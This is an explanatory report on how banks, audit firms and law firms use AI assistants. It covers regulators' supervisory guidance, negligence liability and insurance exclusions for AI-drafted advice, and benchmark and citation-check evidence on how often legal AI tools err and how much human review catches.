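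The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies the government previously called artificial intelligence, so the term covers even an ordinary drafting assistant. The framework sets no enforceable standards for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out, but it shows them what examiners may ask. For example, examiners may consider whether a bank has written down what a system is for, what data it can reach and when a person must review its output. They may also consider how the bank manages the new data that prompts and logs create.

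The framework's main principle is that controls should grow with the harm a failure could do, not with the sophistication of the technology. For example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts (OCC, 2026). This is a sensible way to rank a single mistake, provided someone checks the draft and corrects it. But thousands of advisers may use the same assistant, and one old fact sheet could mislead many of them in the same week. A bank that classed the tool as low-risk because it "only drafts" would miss this. The framework does allow a higher rating, since the effect on customers is one of the factors a bank may weigh.

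### Why nobody can count the failures

No public list covers failures of in-house assistants at banks, brokers and audit firms as Charlotin's database covers court filings, so any count, including zero, would be a guess. The Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC cases concerned consulting reports and marketing studies, not audits.

Most bank supervision is confidential, so a lack of public cases would be weak evidence that banks' internal assistants had not failed. US regulators treat examination reports and related correspondence as confidential supervisory information, which a bank generally may not disclose. They publish formal enforcement orders but handle many lesser problems privately. If an examiner found that an assistant had quoted wrong fees to advisers for months, the bank might fix the fault without its customers learning of it.

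Other disclosure rules make some kinds of failure more likely to become public than others. State laws generally require a company to tell people when it has exposed certain personal data, so a bank whose employee pasted customers' account details into an unapproved chatbot might have to notify those customers. A listed company must tell investors about events that are material to its business, but a few dozen wrong answers would rarely be material. The public record is therefore likely to contain more leaks than cases of bad advice, regardless of which happens more often.

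By June 2026, US bank regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers for its members' examiners. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Many of those banks are small, however, and the OCC, a federal agency, supervises JPMorgan Chase's main bank.

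More questions from examiners may not produce more findings, because federal regulators have recently made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of a bank. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the regulators to drop those policies, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. If the number of criticisms falls, outsiders will struggle to tell whether banks have improved or examiners have become more reluctant to record problems.

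### What the UK's audit regulator found

Auditors check a company's accounts and give an opinion that investors and lenders rely on. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates them. In June 2025 it published a review of how the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve automated tools for use in audits.

According to the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), none of the six firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. Firms that did monitor tools mostly counted how many teams used them, typically to manage software licences. A firm could therefore know that a tool was popular without knowing whether it helped auditors find more errors. Morgan Stanley's adoption figure has the same limitation.

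The finding is often relevant to AI assistants only by analogy. The FRC collected its evidence in 2024 and looked at tools that assess risks or gather audit evidence. Many were data analysis programs, and some used machine learning, for instance to pick out unusual transactions. The firms had also begun to use generative AI, but only in chatbots and similar aids that fell outside the review's definition of an audit tool. The review therefore does not show that firms failed to test their chatbots, and the firms' practices may have changed since 2024.

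Other findings apply more directly to AI assistants. All six firms tested whether a tool worked before releasing it, but they admitted that their approval processes might not address the added risks of AI. Only two recorded a tool's limitations in the approval form; others said they explained them in training or guidance. Firms usually reapproved a tool only after a change, and generally relied on the person in charge of it to notice that the change required a new review. This is a weak safeguard for an assistant whose supplier can update the model without the firm changing anything. One firm required reapproval at least every three years, which is a useful minimum for stable software but far too infrequent for language models.

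The firms also did not generally monitor whether audit teams used only approved tools. They relied on blocking downloads and removing old versions from staff computers. These controls work on installed software, but an auditor can open a public chatbot in a browser unless the firm also blocks the site.

Alongside the review, the FRC published guidance on what firms should document about tools that use AI, calling for "proportionate" records (FRC, 2025). It went further on 30 March 2026 with guidance on generative and agentic AI. *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (FRC, 2026), the announcement, describes this as the first such guidance from any audit regulator in the world. If that is right, the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), had issued no comparable guidance by then, though its staff had published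 a short paper in 2024 on how firms were starting to use generative AI.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) distinguishes bad output from good output that people misuse. Even with a better model, an auditor could misread a sound answer or follow a firm's manual that lets the tool replace work the auditing standards require.

The FRC lists hallucinations, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies as types of bad output. Omissions deserve more attention than they usually get, because checking citations doesn't reveal them. For example, if an auditor asks an assistant to summarise a 90-page loan agreement, the summary might leave out a clause that lets the bank demand early repayment. Every sentence may be true and every page reference correct, but the auditor could wrongly conclude that the company has no urgent debts. The FRC warns that a vague request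 to summarise a document can lead to such omissions, because the tool may shorten every part equally when only some parts matter to the audit.

The guidance also describes an auditor who uploads last year's memo as background, although some of its facts about the company are out of date. The assistant then gives weight to the wrong things. The old fact sheet in the fee example caused the same kind of fault, but here the auditor introduced the outdated document, not the search software.

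The FRC's guidance is written for the central teams that build audit tools and recommends careful design, approval before use, staff training and human review. The law firm RPC, in *The risks and rewards of AI*, notes that the guidance is not prescriptive. RPC also reports that the FRC is setting up a sandbox, where firms can test audit technology with the regulator's input, and a research programme on what keeps firms from adopting such technology. The sandbox could help fill the gap that the 2025 review found if firms used it to audit the same accounts with and without an assistant and compared the errors they caught.

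## Who bears the loss when AI-drafted advice is wrong

A regulator can punish a firm for supervising its assistant badly, but the punishment does not usually repay a client who has lost money. To recover the money, the client has to settle with the firm or sue it. No court appears to have given a final judgment on a client's claim that AI-assisted advice was negligent, so lawyers have to rely on the ordinary rules of professional negligence.

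### What the client has to prove

Suppose a consultancy charges a food company $200,000 for advice on importing an ingredient. The consultancy's in-house assistant drafts the section on costs and gives the import duty as 2 percent, when it is 12 percent. Nobody checks the figure, and the company signs a contract to import $30 million of the ingredient. It pays $3 million more in duty than it expected.

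The company must first show that the firm owed it a duty of care. This is usually easy for a client, because the firm agreed to advise it and the contract normally requires reasonable skill and care. A lender who merely read the report would have a weaker claim, because English law generally lets someone recover a purely financial loss in negligence only if the adviser took on responsibility towards them.

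The company must then show that the firm failed to take reasonable care. A wrong figure alone does not prove this, since careful people also make mistakes. But import duties are published, and a competent consultant would have looked this one up.

The failure must also have caused the loss. If the company would have signed anyway, because nobody else could supply the ingredient, the error did not cause the loss. The company has to show that a proper check would have corrected the figure and that it would then have acted differently, but it does not have to explain why the model wrote 2 percent. Clients of litigators often find causation harder to prove. The family in the Wyoming hoverboard case lost the chance to exclude evidence, but to recover damages from their lawyers they would have to prove that sound motions would have led to a better result.

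Finally, a court works out the amount of the loss by comparing the company's position with the one it would have been in after correct advice. The company has lost $3 million if it could have bought the ingredient at home for the total it had expected to pay, but $2 million if the home supplier would have charged $1 million more.

### Why a machine's draft does not lower the standard

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a government-backed group of legal experts, published a statement in July 2026 on how the law of England and Wales applies to harm caused by AI. The statement is not binding, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes that English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

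The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) applies the usual standard of what a reasonable professional would have done. Courts will need expert evidence on this, and the answer will be "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). The UKJT's examples of carelessness include choosing an unsuitable tool, testing it inadequately and failing to verify its output. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) adds that an AI system cannot be liable, because it is not a legal person, but an employer can be liable for an employee who uses one negligently.

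A client can agree to buy a less thorough service. If the food company had knowingly paid a lower fee for a quick, unchecked draft, the firm might not have had to verify the duty. But a line in the engagement letter that the firm "may use AI" would not have the same effect, because the client could not tell from it that nobody will check the result.

The UKJT also concluded that a professional could be negligent for not using AI when a competent colleague would have. VinciWorks' *Lawyers could be liable for not using AI, UK legal statement warns* describes the UKJT's example of a solicitor who fails to tell a client about AI-assisted review in a case with a very large number of documents. The argument is plausible for this task, because a firm can measure how many relevant documents people and software each find. It is much weaker for drafting advice, where there is no agreed test. The client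 would also have to prove that the software would have found what the lawyer missed.

A client who sues a lawyer for not using AI still has to prove negligence, so VinciWorks, which sells compliance training, goes too far in suggesting that lawyers may now have to justify not using it. The Boston lawyer Christopher Hart knew of no malpractice claim based on a failure to use AI and said there was no clearly defined standard yet, according to New England Biz Law Update's *Experts foresee possible legal malpractice risk for those who eschew AI* (2026).

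Sometimes nobody will be at fault. A firm may test its assistant properly and check the draft carefully, yet miss an error that any competent reviewer would have missed. The Law Gazette reported that Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the UKJT statement, acknowledged this as a possible "liability gap". In such cases, the client bears the whole loss unless the firm guaranteed that its advice was correct, which few firms do.

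### Damages, refunds, costs and discipline

Damages compensate the client for its loss. A fee refund cannot exceed what the client paid, so the food company could recover at most $200,000 of its $3 million loss. A refund is more useful when the client finds the fault before acting on the advice. Deloitte refunded part of its fee to the Australian government without a lawsuit or any proof of loss.

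Costs orders and fines concern a lawyer's conduct in court, and the money goes to the opponent or the court. The amounts are usually small compared with a commercial loss. By May 2026, the highest American fine recorded by Testudo, a specialist AI insurance business, was $110,000, according to Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks*.

A court's response to bad citations can also cause the client's loss. The New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage* describes a case in which the judge struck out the offending papers and entered a default judgment against the defendant. The defendant's lawyer had to pay the other side's legal fees. To recover its own loss from the judgment, the defendant would have to sue the lawyer and prove that it had a good defence in the original case.

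Discipline protects the public by restricting or removing a professional's right to practise. It seldom compensates anyone, and a judge's criticism does not always lead to it. In *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect*, which the same article discusses, a New York court described troubling ethical lapses over citations but decided that they did not warrant a disciplinary investigation. Management consultants, who need no licence, do not face this kind of discipline.

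### How far the claims have got

The UKJT wrote in July 2026 that the law of negligence does not appear to have been applied yet to harm from AI failures. Faegre Drinker's *Gen AI and Legal Malpractice* (2025) reports that malpractice claims arising from AI use are becoming more common in the United States, but gives no examples.

Two recent lawsuits could easily be mistaken for the missing test case.

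Reaves, a Memphis law firm, sued the much larger firm Baker Donelson for malpractice. Baker Donelson had represented it in an employment case that ended in a judgment of more than $3.6 million against Reaves. The AI errors were in Reaves's own court papers, not in Baker Donelson's advice. Bloomberg Law's *Memphis Law Firm Sanctioned Over Repeated Misuse of GenAI Tools* (2026) reported in June that Reaves would have to pay Baker Donelson because of made-up quotations. The sanction does not settle whether Baker Donelson was negligent.

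In the other case, the insurer Nippon Life sued the model maker OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois on 4 March 2026, after a woman used ChatGPT to pursue lawsuits that Nippon considered frivolous. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* reports that in one of them she filed 44 motions and similar papers, which included a citation to a case that does not exist. Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence and abuse of process, among other things, and wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies*). No final judgment appears to be public. Even if Nippon wins, the case will not establish what a firm owes its own client, because Nippon was the woman's opponent and no professional had advised her.

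The insurance broker Gallagher counted 137 percent more AI lawsuits in 2025 than in 2024. But patent, copyright and privacy-related claims made up a third of the total, and Carrier Management (2026), which reported the study, gave no separate figure for professional negligence.

The lack of decided claims is weak evidence that clients have lost nothing. Years can pass between a professional's mistake and the claim, as the law firm Browne Jacobson points out in *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*. Firms and their insurers also settle many claims in private. A client who overpaid because of a wrong figure may never learn that an AI assistant produced it.

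### Caps in the engagement letter

Consultants and accountants commonly limit their liability in the engagement letter to a fixed sum or a multiple of the fee. If the food company accepted a cap of three times the fee, it can recover no more than $600,000, however large its loss. Firms argue that a modest fee cannot pay for an unlimited risk, and that a client who wants more protection can buy it. This is fair when both sides have negotiated the terms. But if AI makes drafting cheaper and fees fall, a cap tied to the fee falls too, while the client's possible loss stays the same.

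American lawyers have less freedom to cap their liability. The ABA's Model Rule 1.8(h) bars a lawyer from limiting malpractice liability in advance unless an independent lawyer represents the client in making that agreement. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act generally requires a business that limits its liability for negligence to show that the limit is reasonable.

Many American courts will also refuse to enforce a cap if the firm was grossly negligent, which roughly means reckless or extremely careless. The food company might argue that the consultancy knew its assistant invented figures, had a written rule that staff must check them, and sent the report out unchecked. The consultancy would answer that one employee forgot one check, which is ordinary carelessness. That argument is probably the stronger one if the report contained a single wrong number, but probably not if it was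 full of invented sources.

### Why the firm can seldom pass the loss to the maker of the model

The main obstacle to recovering a loss from an AI supplier is the supplier's contract. Most AI software providers limit their liability significantly, according to Browne Jacobson, so a firm might have little to claim even if it could prove that the software was defective. Suppliers also typically include disclaimers telling customers to check the output before relying on it, so they can blame a customer who didn't. Testudo, which sells insurance to companies that use AI, told Insurance Insider US that clients suing for negligence do not name legal AI vendors, because the vendors' terms transfer liability to the law firm. Testudo benefits if companies believe this, but its explanation is consistent with Browne Jacobson's account of the contracts.

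Suing the model's maker in negligence is also difficult. The UKJT thinks developers of narrow, task-specific applications may often owe a duty of care, while developers of general-purpose models will generally be less exposed to liability when others use their models in unforeseeable or poorly tested ways. A firm that licensed a tool for calculating import duties would have a better argument than one that connected a general model to its own files. A firm that builds its own assistant chooses the documents, writes the system prompt and decides what to test, so it can blame fewer failures on anyone else.

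Britain's product liability law, which does not require proof of fault, is little help either. The UKJT concluded that the law typically covers AI only when the AI is part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing these rules.

### How professional indemnity insurance responds

Professional indemnity insurance covers a firm against claims that its work was negligent. American insurers usually call it errors and omissions (E&O) cover. The firm pays the first part of each claim, called the deductible, and the insurance pays damages, settlements and legal fees above that amount. It often excludes fines and refunds of the firm's own fees.

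These policies are normally "claims-made", so cover depends on the policy in force when the client makes the claim, not when the firm made the mistake. If an insurer adds an AI exclusion at the next renewal, the firm may therefore have no cover for AI-drafted advice it has already given.

Most policies do not mention AI, an arrangement insurers call "silent" cover. In IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, Sean Burke, a senior broker at Jencap, said underwriters were indicating that they would cover claims involving AI if the firm had used it appropriately. But he thought that if a firm filed a brief with six fictitious cases it had not checked, an insurer might refuse to pay because this was no longer a "legal service". That argument would be weak, because drafting a brief for a client is ordinary legal work, and firms buy this insurance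 in case they do such work carelessly.

A firm can also put its insurance cover at risk when it signs up for an AI tool. An insurer that pays a claim usually takes over the firm's right to recover money from anyone else responsible. Browne Jacobson warns that indemnity policies commonly exclude cases where the firm has limited that right by contract, as it does when it accepts an AI supplier's standard terms. An insurer that does not intend to exclude these cases may need to add wording to the policy.

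English solicitors have more protection. Their regulator requires them to carry insurance on minimum terms that let the insurer exclude only listed matters, as the Legal Services Board's *Clarificatory changes to the SRA Minimum Terms and Conditions* shows, so an insurer cannot add its own AI exclusion. Large firms buy further layers of cover for bigger claims, but the minimum terms do not apply to those layers, according to Howden's *1 April 2026 solicitors’ PII renewal review* (2026). A very large claim could therefore be insured only up to the compulsory amount.

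### Which policies the AI exclusions cover

Reports of insurers "excluding AI" often combine two kinds of exclusion that apply to different policies. Verisk, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, released three optional exclusions effective January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an insurer, wrote its own, much broader exclusion in 2025.

| Exclusion | Policy it is written for | What it removes |
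|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| Verisk CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
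| Berkley "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, E&O, and fiduciary liability | Any claim arising out of the actual or alleged use of AI |

The Verisk descriptions come from *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the Big "I", an association of insurance agents. General liability policies cover accidents such as a visitor's fall, along with "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. A consultancy doesn't rely on these policies when its advice costs a client money, so the Verisk forms would not affect the food company's claim. Berkley's exclusion could, because it is written for E&O policies.

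National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints Berkley's exclusion in full. It applies to AI use "by any person or entity", whether the tool belongs to the firm, a supplier or a stranger. It also applies when a firm fails to detect AI content from a third party. If K&L Gates had held a policy with this exclusion, that part could have applied in *Lacey*, where the AI errors arrived in an email from another firm. Another clause excludes claims over inadequate AI policies or training. Because an "alleged" use is enough, a client that says in its complaint that AI drafted the advice could endanger the firm's cover and its own chance of payment.

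Lawyers for policyholders disagree about how courts will read such exclusions. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) notes that courts interpret "arising out of" broadly, so a loose connection with AI may be enough to exclude a claim. United Policyholders' *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* argues that courts must read exclusions narrowly and will not enforce one that defeats the purpose of the policy. This second argument gets stronger as assistants spread, because if staff use one on nearly every engagement, an absolute exclusion would remove most of the cover the firm had paid for. But the wording of these exclusions is unusually clear. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Carrier Management in July that no leading case had yet tested them.

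It is also unclear how many firms have such an exclusion. Brokers told Insurance Insider US in May 2026 that they had seen some sweeping AI exclusions on lawyers' E&O policies, but that most policies still did not mention AI. The insurer Hamilton introduced broad exclusions as early as 2024. Testudo's co-founder predicted that 95 percent of insurers would adopt the Verisk forms immediately, but in July Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, did not know how many had.

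Lam supports exclusions, arguing that AI creates losses nobody considered when setting premiums and that an insurer unable to exclude them might refuse to insure the business at all. Burke argues that existing policies will work without special AI wording as long as people supervise the tool. A broker at a large firm said insurers were reluctant to harm long relationships by adding a broad exclusion before they understood what coverage it would remove.

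Burke is persuasive about the risk of a single careless lawyer, which insurers have priced for decades. Insurers have more reason to worry about many claims arising from one cause. If a supplier's update made the same model misstate import duties at 200 consultancies, all of them could claim in the same year. Insurers could cap their total payments for AI claims, and some are already introducing such sub-limits. This seems better than an absolute exclusion, which would also remove cover for the single careless lawyer.

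Some insurers now sell separate AI cover. According to Big "I", Testudo planned to cover financial losses that errors in AI output cause to third parties, but it did not plan to insure developers who customise a general model to create a specific application. A consultancy that built its own assistant should therefore ask whether it counts as a developer.

### The $3 million claim worked through

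We assume that the food company proves its whole loss, that the consultancy's insurance has a deductible of $250,000 and a limit above $3 million, and that the consultancy can recover nothing under the supplier's terms. We leave out legal costs.

| Outcome | Client recovers | Client bears | Firm pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap holds, policy covers the claim | $600,000 | $2.4 million | $250,000 | $350,000 |
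| Cap holds, AI exclusion applies | $600,000 | $2.4 million | $600,000 | Nothing |
| Cap fails, policy covers the claim | $3 million | Nothing | $250,000 | $2.75 million |
| Cap fails, AI exclusion applies | $3 million, if the firm can pay | Nothing, if the firm can pay | $3 million | Nothing |

As long as the cap holds, the client bears 80 percent of the loss, whether or not insurance covers the firm. The exclusion only moves $350,000 of the loss from the insurer to the firm. The cap also makes disputes about the size of the loss matter less, because the client would still recover $600,000 if the true loss were $2 million.

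If the cap fails, the insurer has the most to lose and therefore the strongest reason to look for an exclusion. If it finds one, the consultancy owes 15 times its fee. A global firm could pay that, but a small one might go bankrupt, and the client would then bear much of the loss despite winning its claim. American law firms can seldom cap their liability and are usually in one of the last two rows, so their clients have more reason than a consultancy's to ask, before work starts, whether the firm's policy has an AI exclusion.

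## How often assistants err and how much review catches

Clients' and insurers' potential losses depend on how often assistants are wrong and how many errors firms catch before the work goes out. No firm appears to have published an error rate for its in-house assistant. The available figures come from tests of the underlying language models and of research tools that law firms license, and they are hard to compare. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on how far lawyers can rely on AI, notes that such studies measure different tasks and appear slowly while the tools change quickly.

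### What the 2026 tests measured

The most useful recent test for law firms is Legal Research Bench, from the testing company Vals AI. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on AI models, describes the test. A model receives a realistic question about US law and has up to three hours to search cases and web pages before it answers. Another model, GPT-5.4, then grades the answer against an expert-written list of the points a good answer needs. The answer passes only if it covers every point, because a partly correct answer can sound right while leaving out something critical.

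Harvey, the legal AI company, publishes a benchmark in which AI agents work through whole legal matters. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports results for this benchmark and for another called LegalReasonBench. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) shows that short reasoning questions are much easier. The closest equivalent for finance and consulting is *APEX-Agents* (2026), which contains 480 tasks that bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers wrote based on realistic project files.

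| Test and date | Task | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Research Bench, October 2026 | Research questions, 208 in the held-out set | Every point on the list | 55%, up from 48% in July |
| Harvey's benchmark, October 2026 | Whole legal matters | Every criterion | About 25%, up from 7% in May |
| LegalReasonBench, October 2026 | Whole legal matters | Every criterion | No model completed one |
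| LegalBench, October 2026 | Short legal reasoning tasks | Correct answer | 88.6% for the best model |
| APEX-Agents, January 2026 | 160 tasks for each profession | Success on a single attempt | Best scores of 27.3% in banking, 25.9% in law and 22.7% in consulting |

The strict scoring explains much of the difference between these results. In June, an independent evaluation of Harvey's benchmark found that the best model without special legal software met about 83 percent of the individual criteria. If a matter had ten criteria and the model had an independent 83 percent chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten about 16 percent of the time.

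An answer can fail these tests without being false. Some of the 45 percent of answers that failed Legal Research Bench may have stated the law correctly but left out an exception. Such an omission can still harm a client, and checking the citations will not reveal it.

The January scores for banking and consulting are probably too low now, because the best scores came from models, such as GPT-5.2, that newer models have replaced. A bank could get a more accurate figure by testing its own assistant. *BankerToolBench* (2026) provides a set of junior bankers' tasks for this. Its developers worked with 502 current and former investment bankers, and most tasks have more than 100 grading criteria.

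*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) measured how often ChatGPT models invent citations by giving the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of models and checking more than 8,000 citations. It counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the volume and page belonged to a case with a different name. The rate fell from around 25 percent for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 percent for GPT-4o models from mid-2024, but was back up to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

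These rates are for general chatbots. An assistant that retrieves real judgments should invent fewer cases, and models released since GPT-5.1 may too. But the rates leave out real cases cited for points they do not support, so the share of citations with a serious fault was probably higher. The rise after 2024 is also a reason for firms to test each new model rather than assume it is better than the last.

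### Licensed research tools in 2024 and 2025

The best-known test of commercial legal research tools is *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford. The researchers put more than 200 preregistered questions to GPT-4 and to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement.

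Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17 percent of questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33 percent, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent accurately and Westlaw 42 percent. Most of the remaining answers were incomplete, a category that includes refusals. The 2025 journal version of the study, *Hallucination-Free*, reported that a third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of questions. A tool can therefore lower its error rate by answering fewer questions, which makes it safer but less useful.

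Many of the errors involved real law. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* quotes an example in which Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it.

The Stanford figures are out of date. The study did not include LexisNexis's newer assistant, Protégé, released in January 2025, or the new version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released that August. The underlying models have also improved a great deal.

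The closest thing to a repeat is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a July 2025 test of three specialist legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT. Law firms contributed 200 questions with model answers. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI, and other lawyers and law librarians graded all the answers without knowing who had produced them. On a weighted score for accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent and the lawyers 69 percent. The specialist products averaged 80 percent for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher for sources.

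Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and an answer with the correct conclusion but minor errors got two, so a score of 80 percent doesn't mean that 80 percent of the answers were right. The scoring also favoured thorough answers over short ones. The lawyers scored only 18 percent on whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofits, largely because they didn't explain the exceptions. However, they had fewer zero scores overall than the AI products. A firm worried about negligence claims is better off with a short answer that needs expanding than a detailed one that is wrong.

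One question asked about remedies when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognised from context that this was about securities and scored 100 percent, while some of the AI products answered as if it were about real estate. All the products except ChatGPT did much worse on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14 of these.

The largest vendors are missing from the 2025 results. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew its product before publication, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals AI lets vendors withdraw, which may make the published scores look better than the market as a whole. It also means that the test cannot show whether Westlaw has improved on its 33 percent. Lawyers can still get into trouble with such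 tools. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them, according to Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*

### Three checks on a citation

A full cite check determines whether the source exists, whether any quotation from it is exact, and whether the source supports the claim. Software can help with all three, but not equally well.

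Liu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT. They planted errors in half of the excerpts and added 300 case summaries written by language models. AI agents looked for the errors using web search and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. The table shows the results for GPT-5, which caught the most errors.

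| Check | Planted error | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | An impossible volume or page, or a name that belongs to another case | More than 80% |
| Is the quotation exact? | One or two words replaced with synonyms | 95.2% |
| Is the page number right? | A different page of the same case | 52.8% |
| Does the source support the claim? | A changed or invented account of what the court decided | 83.2% |

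Checking that a source exists is the easiest part to automate, because the program only has to look up a citation and compare the name. The main problem is that the database is incomplete. The test included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup missed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 66 percent of them as hallucinated, while GPT-5 flagged 25 percent and found many of the others elsewhere. A firm that connects its checker to Westlaw or Lexis should get fewer of these false alarms.

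Software is also well suited to comparing a quotation with its source. An ordinary text comparison, without a language model, will find a single changed word if it has the full decision. Missing text is again the obstacle, since about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. This also helps explain why GPT-5 missed nearly half of the wrong page references.

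Deciding whether a source supports a claim takes judgment. The checker has to read the relevant part of the decision, separate what the court decided from what one side argued, and compare that with the sentence in the draft. GPT-5's 83 percent is impressive, but real errors may be subtler than planted ones. Real errors are also common. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support.

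Demir also tested whether models answer "none of these" when none of the available authorities fits. In each of 5,314 questions, the model read a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case removed, and had to choose the right description from a list. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six generative models still picked a description in 38 to 86 percent of those questions. Models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text were more cautious, and picked one in as few as 30 percent. But the most cautious of them also rejected the right description in 26 percent of the questions that included it.

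These results probably overstate the problem for a good in-house assistant. Demir used mostly small, cheap models at low reasoning settings and gave them only the passage that cited the case, not the case itself. An assistant that opens the decision has much better evidence. The test does show what can happen if retrieval misses the right document and returns a similar one.

False alarms limit how far firms can rely on automatic checks. In the Princeton test by Liu and colleagues, only 41 percent of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error. The figure was 76 percent for Claude Code, an Anthropic agent running the Opus 4.8 model, but it caught only 63 percent of the errors. About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset were false. In a brief where only one citation in 100 is false, most flags would be false alarms, and a lawyer who has already dismissed 20 of them may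 also dismiss a correct flag.

### *Leiske v. Kidd*: the quotation marks went, the false law stayed

A Delaware case shows why reviewers need to check whether sources support the claims made, as well as whether quotations are accurate. In January 2026 Richard Rollo, a lawyer at Richards Layton & Finger, filed a brief in a dispute over the payment of legal fees. His opponents told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day Rollo's side filed a corrected brief and admitted that they had used generative AI to revise the text and had not verified the citations.

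In an order of 1 July, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will found that counsel's correction removed the quotation marks around fabricated statements of law but kept the statements. For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that people who run a business almost always have a financial stake aligned with it. *Perconti* is a real case about using company money for personal benefit, but it does not contain this idea.

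After the edit, the *Perconti* citation would have passed two of the three checks, because the case exists and there was no longer a quotation to compare with it. Only someone who read the decision could see that the citation was still false. Rollo's side had meanwhile written to the court that the authorities "are real" and supported their arguments. The mistake may have happened because the case was real, which makes it easy to treat a false quotation as a punctuation problem. It is safer to delete the whole sentence until somebody has read the source.

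Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. It is unclear how far the firm had configured the tool, so the case is better evidence about review than about in-house assistants. Rollo had assigned the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, but Will, like the Wyoming judge, wrote that a signer cannot delegate the duty to check. The court then imposed a $2,500 fine in November.

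### How carefully people check AI drafts

People tend to check less when checking is hard work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Labelling data is simpler than reviewing a legal brief, but the finding suggests that lawyers would correct more of an assistant's errors if it showed the relevant passage beside each citation instead of making them search for it.

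*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research on pilots, doctors and soldiers, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks of automated advice when they have a lot on their minds. A lawyer finishing an emergency motion, as at Sullivan & Cromwell, is in that position.

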